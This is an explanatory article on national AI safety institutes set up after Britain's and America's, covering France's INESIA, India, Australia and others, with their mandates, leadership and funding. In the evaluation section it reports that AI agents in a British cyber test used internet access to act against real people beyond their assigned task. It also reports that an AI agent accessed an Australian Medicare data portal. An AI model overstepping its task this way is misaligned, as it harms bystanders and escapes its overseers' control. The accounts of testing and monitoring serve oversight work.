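# National AI Safety Institutes Founded After the First Wave: France, India, Australia and Others

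## What an AI safety institute is, and who founded one from 2024 onward

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that studies and tests advanced AI systems and advises the state on their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, India and Australia have since set up or named their own. The European Union gave similar work to an office of the European Commission, and Kenya takes part in the institutes' international work but has not founded one. The names vary. France's body has both "evaluation" and "security" in its title, Britain's now has "security", and the current American name does not include "safety".

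Most of the work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier model may become ordinary within a year. Private companies build nearly all of these models, and those companies are foreign to most of the governments in question.

### What an institute does

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave the fullest early account of what an AI safety institute does in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The new institute would evaluate advanced AI systems, research safety, and pass information between government, companies, academics and other countries. The department wanted to test models itself because AI companies were running most of the existing tests in-house, without a common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results.

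An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. The department named four areas for its early evaluations: help a model might give criminals or weapon-makers, harm to society such as biased outputs, weaknesses in a system's safeguards, and abilities that could let a system escape human control.

In 2026, for example, the British institute measured how well Claude Mythos Preview, a model the American company Anthropic announced that April, could attack computer networks. Testers began with "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden item. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

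Such exercises test one skill at a time, while a real attack chains dozens of steps together. The institute had therefore built a simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", in which an attacker needs 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full control. It estimated that a human would need about 20 hours. Testers gave the model access to the network, directed it to attack, and let it use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

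The institute concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own once it had been given access to the network. The simulation had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so the result does not show how it would perform against a well-defended target. The model's performance was also still improving when the token budget ran out. In a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which centres on the technology that runs industrial equipment, the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so its failure there provided little evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

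The AI Security Institute soon recorded higher scores with a newer version of the same model, which solved "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. A government that had tested only the earlier version would have underestimated the newer one, even though both had the same name.

Tests like these can do harm. In August 2026 the institute reported that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had used internet access during a cyber evaluation to take sustained action against real people, well beyond their assigned task. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened control of internet access, begun to monitor runs in real time and resumed most of its evaluations, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped,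 and a new institute that wants to run such tests will need access to comparable security expertise.

Pre-deployment access is a developer's permission to test a model before its public release, while the developer can still fix what the testers find. The British institute, then still called the AI Safety Institute, announced in its third progress report that it had begun such testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. They also consider the arrangement weak because the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and depends on the companies' goodwill. That goodwill looked uncertain in September 2026, when Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the institute would not get to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's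 new models. It would be Anthropic's second such refusal within a month.

### How it differs from a regulator, a standards body and a university laboratory

A regulator has powers under law, such as the power to demand information or impose penalties. The British department said from the start that its institute would not be a regulator, would not declare any system "safe" and would not be responsible for a company's decision to release one. The institute has influence through its findings and the people it shares them with.

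Some later governments have separated institutes from regulators less clearly. The EU AI Office does the technical work of an institute and also supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. When Australia announced its institute, Ayres and Charlton (2025), in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, promised that it would have the capability to ensure that AI companies comply with Australian law, which sounds like a regulator's job. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which hosts the institute, describes a more modest role of supplying regulators with technical information. According to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, the Australian government proposed an AI safety regulator in November 2026, after an AI agent had accessed a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

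A standards body writes methods that let different people do something the same way and compare their results. An AI safety institute applies such methods to particular models and reports what it finds. In practice the two overlap, and the American institute has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Institutes also write guidance together. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the first best-practice document from their international network, completed in 2026, which advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, keeping test settings comparable and logging results.

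University laboratories also test AI models, and an institute's published research can look much like theirs. The AI Security Institute, for example, has published a study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science*. But a university group chooses its own questions, does not answer to a minister, and lacks access to secret information. The British department argued in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge. A test of whether a model can help build a chemical weapon is hard to design or mark without knowing which steps are dangerous. This argument is weaker for tests of bias or of performance in different languages, where universities may know as much as the state or more.

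### The first institutes and their new names

Britain's AI Safety Institute had two earlier names, the Foundation Model Taskforce and the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the permanent body on 26 October 2023, according to Donelan's *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced the formal launch on 2 November, as the Bletchley summit closed. At the summit, 28 countries by the institute's count, including China, signed a declaration that AI poses significant risks. The White House announced the American institute in the same days, after President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI.

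Japan opened an institute in February 2024 inside its Information-technology Promotion Agency. That May, Singapore gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre, an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University. Australian ministers later said that their country had committed at the next summit in the series, held in Seoul that same month, to founding an institute. They said this at a November 2025 press conference, which the Australian government published as Ayres's *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute* (2025).

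By then both of the first institutes had changed their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government presented the change as a shift towards crime and national security, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the 2023 plan, which had included tests for biased outputs and systemic discrimination.

The American change went further. In June 2025, NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would turn the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The announcement's title, as listed on the US Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page, calls the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". CAISI would be industry's main point of contact in government for testing. Its tasks, as listed in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards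 and Innovation*, also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The centre therefore kept a testing role but gained a diplomatic task that could bring it into conflict with partners that have binding AI laws, especially the EU.

A second American renaming came in September 2026, when President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). CAISI then became CAISSI. Its new page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes its role in the same sentence as before, with "SI" in place of "AI", so the change appears to be only in wording.

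Other changes at the centre matter more to its partners. In November 2026 an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), said the centre had $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and no permanent head. It had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and two former officials said the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. Critics feared political interference with the findings, while others thought closeness to the president might bring the centre more money and influence.

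### The later entrants

The table lists the countries and one bloc that created or designated a body after the British and American announcements. The Network is the international association of institutes, founded in November 2024. The last column is based on its 2026 membership list. Dates that give only a month or a year are approximate.

| Country or bloc | Announced | Operational | Host | New or designated | In the Network |
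|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | December 2023 | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | New, inside an existing agency | Yes |
| European Union (EU AI Office) | January 2024 | June 2024 | European Commission | New office, also a regulator | Yes |
| Canada | April 2024 | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | New | Yes |
| South Korea | May 2024 | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | New, inside a state research institute | Yes |
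| Singapore | May 2024 | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Designated | Yes |
| Kenya | November 2024, as a Network member | No institute of its own | Existing government office | Designated | Yes |
| India | January 2025 | In stages from 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | New, with partner institutions | No |
| France (INESIA) | 31 January 2025 | During 2025 | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security | New name for joint work by existing bodies | Yes |
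| Australia | 25 November 2025 | 2 June 2026 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | New, inside the department | Yes |

"Operational" refers to very different events in different countries. In Australia, it rests on a statement by a minister, Charlton, who told a business audience in Canberra that the institute was operational "as of today" (*Speech to AFR AI Summit*). Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption* dates this to 2 June 2026. The announcement date comes from a ministerial briefing, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026). France had less to set up. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) describes a grouping of four existing organisations with no new legal structure, and those organisations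 already had staff and premises.

Membership of the Network does not reliably show whether a country has an institute. Australia was a founding member a year before it announced its institute. India has an institute but is not among the ten members in either the 2026 list or *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government's December 2025 release announcing the Network's change of name.

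### What a later entrant has to decide

A government that founds an AI safety institute must first say whether the institute will monitor the most dangerous capabilities of frontier models, help regulators with harms that people already face, or promote the use of AI at home. The choice affects whom it hires. After Australia announced its institute, Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, asked researchers what it would need. Alexander Saeri of the University of Queensland and MIT wanted a mission statement centred on frontier risks and money for the computing power to test frontier systems. Michael Noetel, also of the University of Queensland, ranked leadership among the most important needs because the head would have to negotiate with AI companies for access.

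The institutes differ in form. France joined up existing agencies, South Korea used a state research institute, Kenya used an existing office, and India spread the work among universities and other partners. Building on existing organisations is cheaper and quicker, but it leaves the new body reliant on people who have other duties. Australia spent two years weighing binding rules for high-risk AI before it settled on an institute, and then had to find the budget, the staff and a director.

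A new institute needs models to test, and it has to choose tests that a small team can run well. It can share some of that work through the Network, though doing so takes staff time. It also has to decide how its findings will reach the authorities that can act on them, which for an institute in an EU member state include the EU AI Office.

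## Deciding what the institute is for: how later mandates differ from the first ones

Most AI safety institutes' mandates are policy papers, press releases or web pages, which a minister can rewrite without a vote in parliament. The British government did so in February 2025, when it took bias and freedom of speech out of its institute's work. South Korea instead put its institute's tasks into a statute, the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026.

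None of the six institutes in the table has the statutory powers of a regulator. Their mandates differ in which risks and systems they cover, whom they serve and how far they promote the use of AI.

| Institute | Risks | Systems | Main users of its work | Promotion of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (2023) | Misuse, harm to society, weak safeguards, loss of control | Frontier models, and narrow AI that could do great harm | Policymakers at home and abroad | Left to the ministry |
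| United States (2024) | National security, public safety, individual rights | Advanced AI | Government, companies, researchers | Expected to follow from safety |
| South Korea (2024) | Danger to people and property, loss of public trust | AI in general | Government and Korean AI companies | Yes, by helping companies compete |
| India (2025) | Any harm to citizens from AI | AI in general | Ministries, companies, researchers | Yes, as part of a national AI programme |
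| France (2025) | National security, unreliable systems, breaches of the EU AI Act | All systems under the Act, including advanced models | Regulators, security agencies, researchers | Expected to follow from public trust |
| Australia (2026) | Emerging risks and harms that people already face | AI in general, with a focus on frontier models | Government agencies and regulators | "Responsible use", with business guidance left to another body |

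### The British and American starting point

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave the British institute a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute's first task was to set up tests for the powerful models the UK government expected in 2024.

The British mandate covered few kinds of AI system but many kinds of harm. It included frontier models and any narrow AI (systems that perform one specific task) with a high potential for harm. The department's definition of AI safety included deliberate and accidental harm, whether physical, psychological, social or economic, and whether to one person or to the whole world. The institute could therefore study how an advanced chatbot affects lonely users, but would probably not have examined ordinary software for sorting job applications.

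The department also separated testing AI from promoting it. The institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, had looked for new uses of AI in public services and worked to strengthen the country's AI capabilities. The department kept those two jobs when the taskforce became an institute, which took on only the safety research. The department still expected safer systems to lead to wider adoption, but it did not ask the institute to promote adoption.

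The US Department of Commerce based its 2024 strategic vision for the American institute on two principles: beneficial AI depends on safety, and safety depends on science. The vision also treats safety as a condition for innovation.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared these two bodies with Japan's, which it counts as part of the same wave. It found that all three were technical government institutions with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI, and that none had regulatory powers or "catch-all" responsibility for AI in its country. Their core functions were research, standards and cooperation, and evaluations were central to their work. France, India and Australia also gave their institutes a technical role without regulatory powers. The main difference is that these later institutes cover a much wider range of AI.

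### Which risks and which systems

France went furthest in tying its institute, INESIA, to existing law. Fabien Le Voyer directs the AI programme at Inria, the national computer science institute and one of the four organisations that make up INESIA. In Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025), he said a "major difference" from other institutes was that INESIA works within a regulatory framework, the EU AI Act. It would therefore study all the kinds of system the Act regulates, not only generative or advanced ones.

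Le Voyer referred in particular to Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, which set requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. Providers must make these systems accurate, robust and secure against attack, and explain to users how they work. But the Act does not set a numerical threshold for accuracy or a procedure for proving robustness. INESIA's job is to develop the metrics and test protocols that would let a regulator or a company check whether a system meets the requirements. This work is closer to product testing than to the British search for dangerous capabilities.

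INESIA also has a security task. LNE (2025), the national metrology and testing laboratory and another of the four members, lists three missions: evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation. It gives the institute's aims as national security and public trust. The Economy Ministry explained this combination in a statement quoted by Campus France, saying it wanted tools to secure the technology and to set limits on its use in medicine, education, industry and information. A mandate limited to frontier models would have left out most of the systems used in hospitals and schools.

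India's mandate is broader still. In its 2025 call for partner institutions, IndiaAI, the agency that runs the government's national AI programme, made the institute responsible for protecting citizens from "any harm from the use of AI". It then set out four tasks:

- research and development on Indian tools, benchmarks and measurement systems for reducing AI risks
- frameworks, guidelines and protocols specific to India
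- training and awareness programmes
- preparation for "next-generation AI systems"

Only the last of these comes close to the British focus on frontier models, and it is the least specific.

India's institute was meant to emphasise Indian research from the start. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), which announced the institute, promised research "based on Indian datasets" and suited to the country's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity. This makes technical sense, because a safety filter that catches abuse in English may miss it in Tamil, or in Hindi typed in Latin letters, and a bias test that uses American racial categories will not detect caste prejudice. Foreign institutes have little reason to build tests for these problems. The programme's second call for projects, in the same announcement, covered deepfake detection, watermarking, ethical frameworks, risk assessment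 and stress testing. Most of these concern the misuse or poor performance of existing AI.

Australia's mandate covers both future and present risks. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources briefed ministers in February 2026 on three objectives, each with a matching function:

- **Help government understand developments in AI.** The institute monitors new capabilities, risks and effects, tests advanced systems and works with the Network. It also follows how other countries and institutions try to reduce the risks.
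- **Help agencies and regulators respond.** It shares evidence with them, tracks whether they carry out measures against known risks, and looks for risks that nobody has taken on.
- **Shape how people develop, use and govern advanced AI, in line with Australia's interests.** It works with experts at home and abroad and passes on advice about good practice.

The department distinguished "upstream" risks, which arise as developers build more capable models, from "downstream" harms, which appear once people use them. One team tracks both. Australia's AI Safety Institute says on its public page that it will focus on advanced and frontier models, including agents that pursue goals on their own, and will monitor the effects of AI on families, communities and businesses.

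South Korea's AI Basic Act is similarly general. It allows the science minister to run an institute that protects people's lives, health and property from AI risks and maintains public trust in the technology. Its tasks include analysing risks, studying evaluation methods and standards, and cooperating with other countries.

### Whom the institute serves and whether it promotes AI

The British department originally intended the institute's work for audiences including policymakers, regulators, companies, academics, foreign governments and the public. It also suggested that the institute could be a trusted intermediary between AI companies, which competition law and commercial secrecy discourage from sharing safety information directly. The AI Security Institute now describes its purpose more simply, as informing governments "so they can keep the public safe".

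Australia chose an equally limited audience. Its institute advises agencies and regulators and does not run an advisory service for the public. Businesses get guidance from the National AI Centre, a separate body that encourages safe and responsible adoption and turns the institute's findings into practical advice. As in Britain, one body tests AI and supplies evidence while another promotes the technology. The separation is incomplete, because both bodies belong to the same department and the institute's public page includes promoting "responsible use of AI" among the government work it supports.

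In India the two aims are much closer together. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, announced the institute alongside more than 18,000 graphics processors for Indian AI developers and a call for proposals to build Indian foundation models. Vaishnaw said the purpose of the whole package was economic inclusion, giving people at the bottom of society access to modern technology. The institute is part of a programme that also aims to strengthen India's position in AI. If the institute found a serious fault in a model the programme had paid for, it would have to report a failure of its own parent organisation.

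South Korea focused its institute more on industry than Britain did. When the institute opened in November 2024, its director, Kim Myung-joo, described it as a partner for companies rather than a regulator, and said it would help Korean firms deal with safety problems that could hold them back in foreign markets.

French officials expected trust in AI to lead to its adoption. *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), a government dossier by the Comité interministériel de l'intelligence artificielle, places INESIA in a programme for "taming" AI, alongside public discussion evenings called AI cafés and talks with trade unions. It also describes the institute as a first in Europe, which is true only if one excludes Britain, which is no longer in the EU, and the EU AI Office, which is not a national body.

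*Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, a paper by the French think tank Institut Montaigne, proposed a national AI authority that would evaluate the performance and risks of the most advanced systems and help AI companies manage those risks. It warned that France had fallen behind Britain, the United States and Singapore, and recommended an evaluation centre in 2024 as a first step. INESIA, created in January 2025, is closer to that first step than to the full authority. It has no legal personality, so it cannot issue orders or fines in its own name.

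### India's argument for copying no existing model

Four months before India announced its institute, Rudra Chaudhuri, then director of the research centre Carnegie India, argued in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (2024) that the country should not imitate anyone. He drew on conversations with people in industry, government and civil society, whom he found divided.

Supporters thought an institute on India's own terms could encourage other developing countries to found theirs, which would give rich countries less control over global safety norms. Supporters also saw a practical need, because the government might not have people with the skills to test AI systems. Many of them cared at least as much about access to computing power as about safety, which they regarded as mainly a British and American concern.

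Sceptics in industry and government asked whether an Indian institute would become "yet another bureaucracy for regulation". Several ministries already had their own views on AI rules, and companies did not want one more office to deal with. Some also suspected that India was considering one only because Western governments wanted it to.

Chaudhuri traced much of this scepticism to a belief that the existing institutes were essentially rule-making bodies. In fact, none of the three that Araujo and colleagues studied had regulatory powers. But the worry had some basis, because an institute that writes guidelines can influence later regulation even if it never enforces anything, and writing guidelines became one of the Indian institute's four tasks.

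Chaudhuri proposed leaving regulation to the ministries rather than the new body. He pointed to India's digital public infrastructure, the shared systems on which public and private services run, where the government had built privacy protection into the code instead of relying on American- or European-style regulation. The new body, which need not be called an institute, could likewise be a place for building things, perhaps at a leading technical university or in a centre for social projects. It would offer laboratories for work on agriculture, water and health, cheap computing power, and open models that researchers could adapt with local data. Technologists from Kenya and Nauru could work there alongside Germans and Americans.

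This is an attractive plan for spreading useful AI, but it has little to do with safety testing. Chaudhuri did not explain who would find out whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid, or how a laboratory for farming applications could detect this risk. The government adopted part of the approach, choosing a network of partner institutions over a single central laboratory and seeking safety methods "relevant to the developing world". But it kept the word "safety" in the name and made risk reduction the first task.

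### Australia's promise about company compliance

The confusion that Indian companies had feared did arise in Australia, but there the government's own announcement caused it. On 25 November 2025, Information Age reported that, according to the governing Labor Party, the new institute would "ensure AI companies comply with Australian laws". This was a fair reading of the ministers' press release.

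In February 2026 Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources told ministers that the institute was "not a compliance or enforcement body" and "has no statutory powers".

The department's earlier papers suggest that the government had not weakened the institute in the three months between. A submission that an official cleared on 24 November, the day before the announcement, already described the institute's purpose as monitoring, testing and sharing information. The attached plan covered recruitment, computer systems and a testing capability, but did not mention investigators or legal powers. Officials blacked out parts of these documents before releasing them, so the hidden parts may discuss other options. But at the press conference on the day of the announcement, Ayres and Assistant Minister Andrew Charlton also spoke only of advising government, testing models, watching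 for threats and cooperating with institutes abroad.

The press release probably merged the institute's job with the regulators'. If the institute's tests show, for example, that a chatbot gives people with foreign names worse advice on renting a home, the institute can pass the evidence to the authority responsible for discrimination law, which can act against the company. The institute contributes to compliance this way, but only the regulator can enforce it. The November submission made the two roles easy to confuse by calling the institute "a key element of Australia's regulatory approach to AI".

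Joseph Mitchell, assistant secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions, welcomed the institute as "an important first step" in making sure that AI models, including foreign ones, followed Australian laws and standards. But the institute has no enforcement powers, so it can document a breach but cannot make a foreign developer correct it. Under its mandate, it monitors regulators more closely than companies, since it tracks whether agencies act on the risks it reports. In November 2026, the government proposed a separate AI safety regulator, which suggests that the institute did not meet the need for enforcement.

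Charlton had defended the choice of an institute by arguing that any rules made in 2025 would be out of date within six or twelve months, whereas an institute could keep learning. That is a good reason to have a permanent technical team but a weaker reason to do without new rules, because rules about the outcome of using a system can last much longer than rules about a particular technique. Australia's AI Safety Institute describes the country's approach as resting on existing laws for privacy, consumer protection, online safety, workers' rights and discrimination. Those laws are largely technology-neutral, so new models do not automatically make them obsolete.

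### The case for a broad mandate and the case against it

A broad mandate suits a country that has regulators to support. Under the EU AI Act, French authorities need ways to test hiring software and medical systems, whether or not anyone is studying frontier models. Separate bodies for testing these products and frontier models would compete for the same few specialists and use many of the same methods. For example, a test of whether small changes to an input can fool a system is useful for both medical scanners and chatbots.

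A broad mandate also lets a later institute contribute something new. Britain had a two-year start on Australia and far more experience of testing unreleased models. An Australian or Indian team that repeated the British cyber tests with fewer staff would probably add little, while a good test in an Indian language might find faults that nobody else had looked for. The public may also be more willing to pay for an institute that deals with harms they recognise.

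The main counterargument is that other bodies are often doing the broader work already. According to Information Age, Michael Noetel argued that the new Australian institute needed a strong leader who concentrated on frontier AI and had credibility in Silicon Valley, because other parts of the government were focused on current AI risks and on adoption. This is persuasive for Australia, which has established regulators and a National AI Centre, but less so for a country whose regulators have no technical staff. The institute there may be the only place a consumer or health authority can turn for help.

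Daily requests may also crowd out slower research. A regulator with a complaint about a deepfake wants an answer this week, while a test for a model's ability to deceive its operators may take months to build and may find nothing. A small team with both jobs will tend to answer the regulator first. Ranking the jobs would help, but India's four tasks are not ranked. Success in protecting people from "any harm" is also hard to judge. Britain's mission to minimise surprise is vague too, but an outsider could check whether the British institute had run tests in each of its four early areas.

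An institute whose parent organisation promotes AI use has a reason to present bad results gently or to delay them. Making a separate body responsible for adoption reduces that pressure, provided the testers can publish without that body's approval. Supporters of a joint mandate reply that people will not use technology they distrust, so honest testing also helps adoption. That may be right over several years, but a minister about to launch an AI service may not want to wait for that benefit.

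Australia's department tried to accommodate both views. It gave the institute a broad set of functions, but its establishment plan put recruiting technical experts first, so that they could begin assessing the risks and capabilities of frontier models.

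## Building an institute from existing agencies: France's INESIA

France already had four public organisations that tested, researched or secured AI systems when it announced INESIA on 31 January 2025. The government grouped them under one name and put two other state bodies in charge. Because INESIA has no legal personality, it cannot employ people, sign contracts or hold money in its own name.

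### From a think tank's proposal to the Paris summit

The Institut Montaigne had asked for a national AI authority, starting with an evaluation centre in 2024. In March 2024, the government's own AI commission proposed, among other measures, a €10 billion investment fund for AI. The government did not adopt that proposal, but in February 2025 it promised to invest the same amount by 2029 through Bpifrance, the public investment bank, according to *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), a review of French AI policy by the Cour des comptes, the national audit court. The government planned €36 million for INESIA, less than half a percent of the €10 billion.

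In May 2024 France adopted the Seoul Declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI. Campus France reported that the government later presented INESIA as a way to act on the declaration's priorities. Clara Chappaz, the secretary of state for AI and digital affairs, inaugurated the institute on 31 January 2025, ten days before France and India opened an AI summit in Paris. More than 100 countries sent representatives to the summit, and trustworthy AI was one of its five themes.

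Britain had launched its institute at its own summit in 2023, and France would have looked unprepared if it had hosted a summit without an institute. The government probably timed the announcement of INESIA to the French summit, since it had not yet chosen who would manage the institute's money.

### What the four members contribute

| Member | Ordinary job | Contribution to INESIA |
|---|---|---|
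| ANSSI | Protects the computer systems of the state and of vital services | Knowledge of real cyberattacks and of how to secure AI systems |
| Inria | Carries out research in computer science | New methods of evaluation |
| LNE | Measures and tests products | Repeatable test procedures and long experience of using them |
| PEReN | Gives digital regulators technical help | Tools and analysis for enforcing the rules |

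According to LNE, by February 2025 it had worked on AI measurement for more than 15 years and completed over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems. A measurement laboratory has to define exactly what a score means, repeat the test under the same conditions and state how far the result might be off. Testing frontier models requires the same care. The British institute's cyber results, for example, depended partly on how many tokens the testers let the model use. But a laboratory that has tested hundreds of image-recognition systems still has to learn how to test an agent that plans and carries out an attack.

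Inria contributes research. It led development of a public leaderboard that ranks large language models suited to French language and culture. In March 2025 it also agreed to work with Viginum, the government service that watches for foreign manipulation of online debate.

ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, has its own reasons to want better evaluation. In a statement for the Paris summit, it advised organisations to design their systems to cope with the prolonged loss of an AI component, and to prepare for doubts about the component that a cybersecurity analysis could not quickly settle. An analyst can search the code of ordinary software for a flaw, but a neural network consists largely of numbers set during training, most of which nobody can read as instructions. The agency therefore called for more research on evaluation and on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives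 at its outputs. It cannot do all of this research itself, and Inria is an obvious partner.

PEReN works for regulators, who often need to know how an online service behaves without relying on the company's description of it. It gives INESIA a link to the authorities that can act on a finding, which a pure research laboratory would lack.

Suppose the government wanted to know whether a new model could help an amateur break into a hospital's network. ANSSI would know which steps are hard for a beginner. LNE could turn those steps into a test that other laboratories can repeat, and Inria could study why the model's safeguards failed. PEReN could help a regulator check whether the version on sale had the same fault. The best argument for bringing the members together is that none of them could do all of this well alone.

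### Who is in charge

The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), part of the prime minister's services, leads INESIA jointly with the Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE), which handles industrial policy at the Economy Ministry. The SGDSN could instruct ANSSI, which is part of it, but it has to persuade the other three members because they answer to other ministers.

The SGDSN's usual work is persuading other parts of government. Agnès Romatet-Espagne, its director of international, strategic and technological affairs, called it a "fabrique de consensus", or consensus factory, at a parliamentary hearing on hybrid threats on 27 May 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 71*, 2026). Hybrid threats are hostile acts by foreign states that stop short of open war. Romatet-Espagne said other ministries do not see the secretariat as defending one ministry's interests.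 Once they have approved a set of recommendations, it names someone to lead on each, sets deadlines and checks progress. Yann Briand, a deputy director, added that it could bring every ministry to the table and force them to find a solution. In Britain and Germany, a single ministry tends to lead on hybrid threats.

These officials were praising their own organisation, but their account explains why the government might choose it to coordinate four bodies that report to different superiors. The SGDSN also has the sensitive knowledge needed to test for weapons risks. Romatet-Espagne's directorate provides France's technical expertise in four international export control systems, which cover missiles, nuclear technology, biological weapons and other sensitive goods.

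The DGE, by contrast, wants French companies to develop and sell AI, and it leads or co-leads five of the six other programmes in INESIA's part of the AI budget, worth €166.3 million together. This gives it the same conflict of interest as the parent of India's institute, which also funds AI development. The SGDSN's involvement reduces this problem because its officials have no industrial policy to defend, but they prefer secrecy. A finding that embarrasses a French company and also reveals a security weakness could give both agencies a reason to delay publication.

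### The planned €36 million

The €36 million for INESIA was to come from France 2030, the state's main investment programme. By 30 June 2025, five months after the announcement, the state had not formally assigned any of the money to a recipient. The Cour des comptes lists INESIA alongside six other programmes for AI built into devices, energy-saving AI and trustworthy AI.

| Programme | First announced | First money committed | Planned (€m) | Committed by 30 June 2025 (€m) | Paid by then (€m) |
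|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI built into devices, call for projects | November 2021 | May 2023 | 65.6 | 65.6 | 18.3 |
| European microelectronics project | 2022 | July 2023 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| **INESIA** | January 2025 | None yet | 36.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Research facilities for decentralised computing | November 2021 | December 2022 | 24.9 | 24.9 | 8.7 |
| Energy-saving AI for local authorities | June 2023 | July 2023 | 18.7 | 18.7 | 3.3 |
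| DeepGreen, an open-source platform | April 2023 | November 2023 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 9.2 |
| Testing facilities for particular sectors | November 2021 | July 2023 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 5.8 |

INESIA was the only programme without committed money, but it was also by far the newest. Five of the other six had waited more than five months, and two had waited at least 18 months. Delays were common across French AI policy, and by the same date the state had spent only 35% of the money for the second phase of its national AI strategy.

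Even so, INESIA should have been one of the quicker programmes to start. The government had chosen its four members before announcing it, whereas several of the other programmes had to hold a competition or agree plans with European partners. INESIA's legal form may have caused part of the delay. France 2030 pays through "operators", organisations such as Bpifrance that manage the contracts and distribute the money. INESIA needs another organisation to do this, and by June 2025 the government had not named one.

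The first large sum since then went to Inria, a member of INESIA, which launched a research programme in September 2026 on evaluating the security and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. The programme has €13.5 million and is part of France 2030, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026), a notice from the information service of the national research centre CNRS. If the money comes from INESIA's €36 million, it is more than a third of the total. If it was also the first commitment, INESIA waited almost 20 months for it, about as long as the slowest programme in the table.

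The whole €36 million is roughly half of what the British institute spends in a year. The comparison understates French capacity because it leaves out the salaries and laboratories that the four members already pay for. But their staff have other duties, and freeing them for INESIA requires new money or dropping existing work.

The budget of the SGDSN, ANSSI's parent body, will rise by €23 million to €318 million in 2026, according to a summary from the Sénat, the upper house of parliament. The extra money is for cybersecurity, protection against foreign online interference and support for the intelligence services. Some of it may help INESIA indirectly, since ANSSI's specialists can use the same skills to test AI, but it may also draw them towards more urgent work. Romatet-Espagne told the deputies that ANSSI's cooperation with foreign partners was already limited by the number of staff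 it could spare.

### Work by the members and work by the institute

ANSSI has continued to work on AI under its own name. For the Paris summit it ran an exercise on AI and cybersecurity at Campus Cyber, a centre that brings together companies and public bodies in the field. The exercise used 11 guiding questions and involved the public and private sectors (ANSSI, 2025). In 2026 ANSSI's incident-response team, CERT-FR, published an overview of threats from generative AI and threats to it. Large language models help both defenders and attackers, and CERT-FR (2026) warned that these uses change so quickly that the assessment needs regular updating.

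This work is useful, but ANSSI could have done it without INESIA. The same is true of much of LNE's testing, which began long before 2025. INESIA's own contribution would be work that needs two or more members, such as a cyber test that ANSSI designs and LNE makes repeatable. Counting everything the members publish about AI would exaggerate what INESIA has added.

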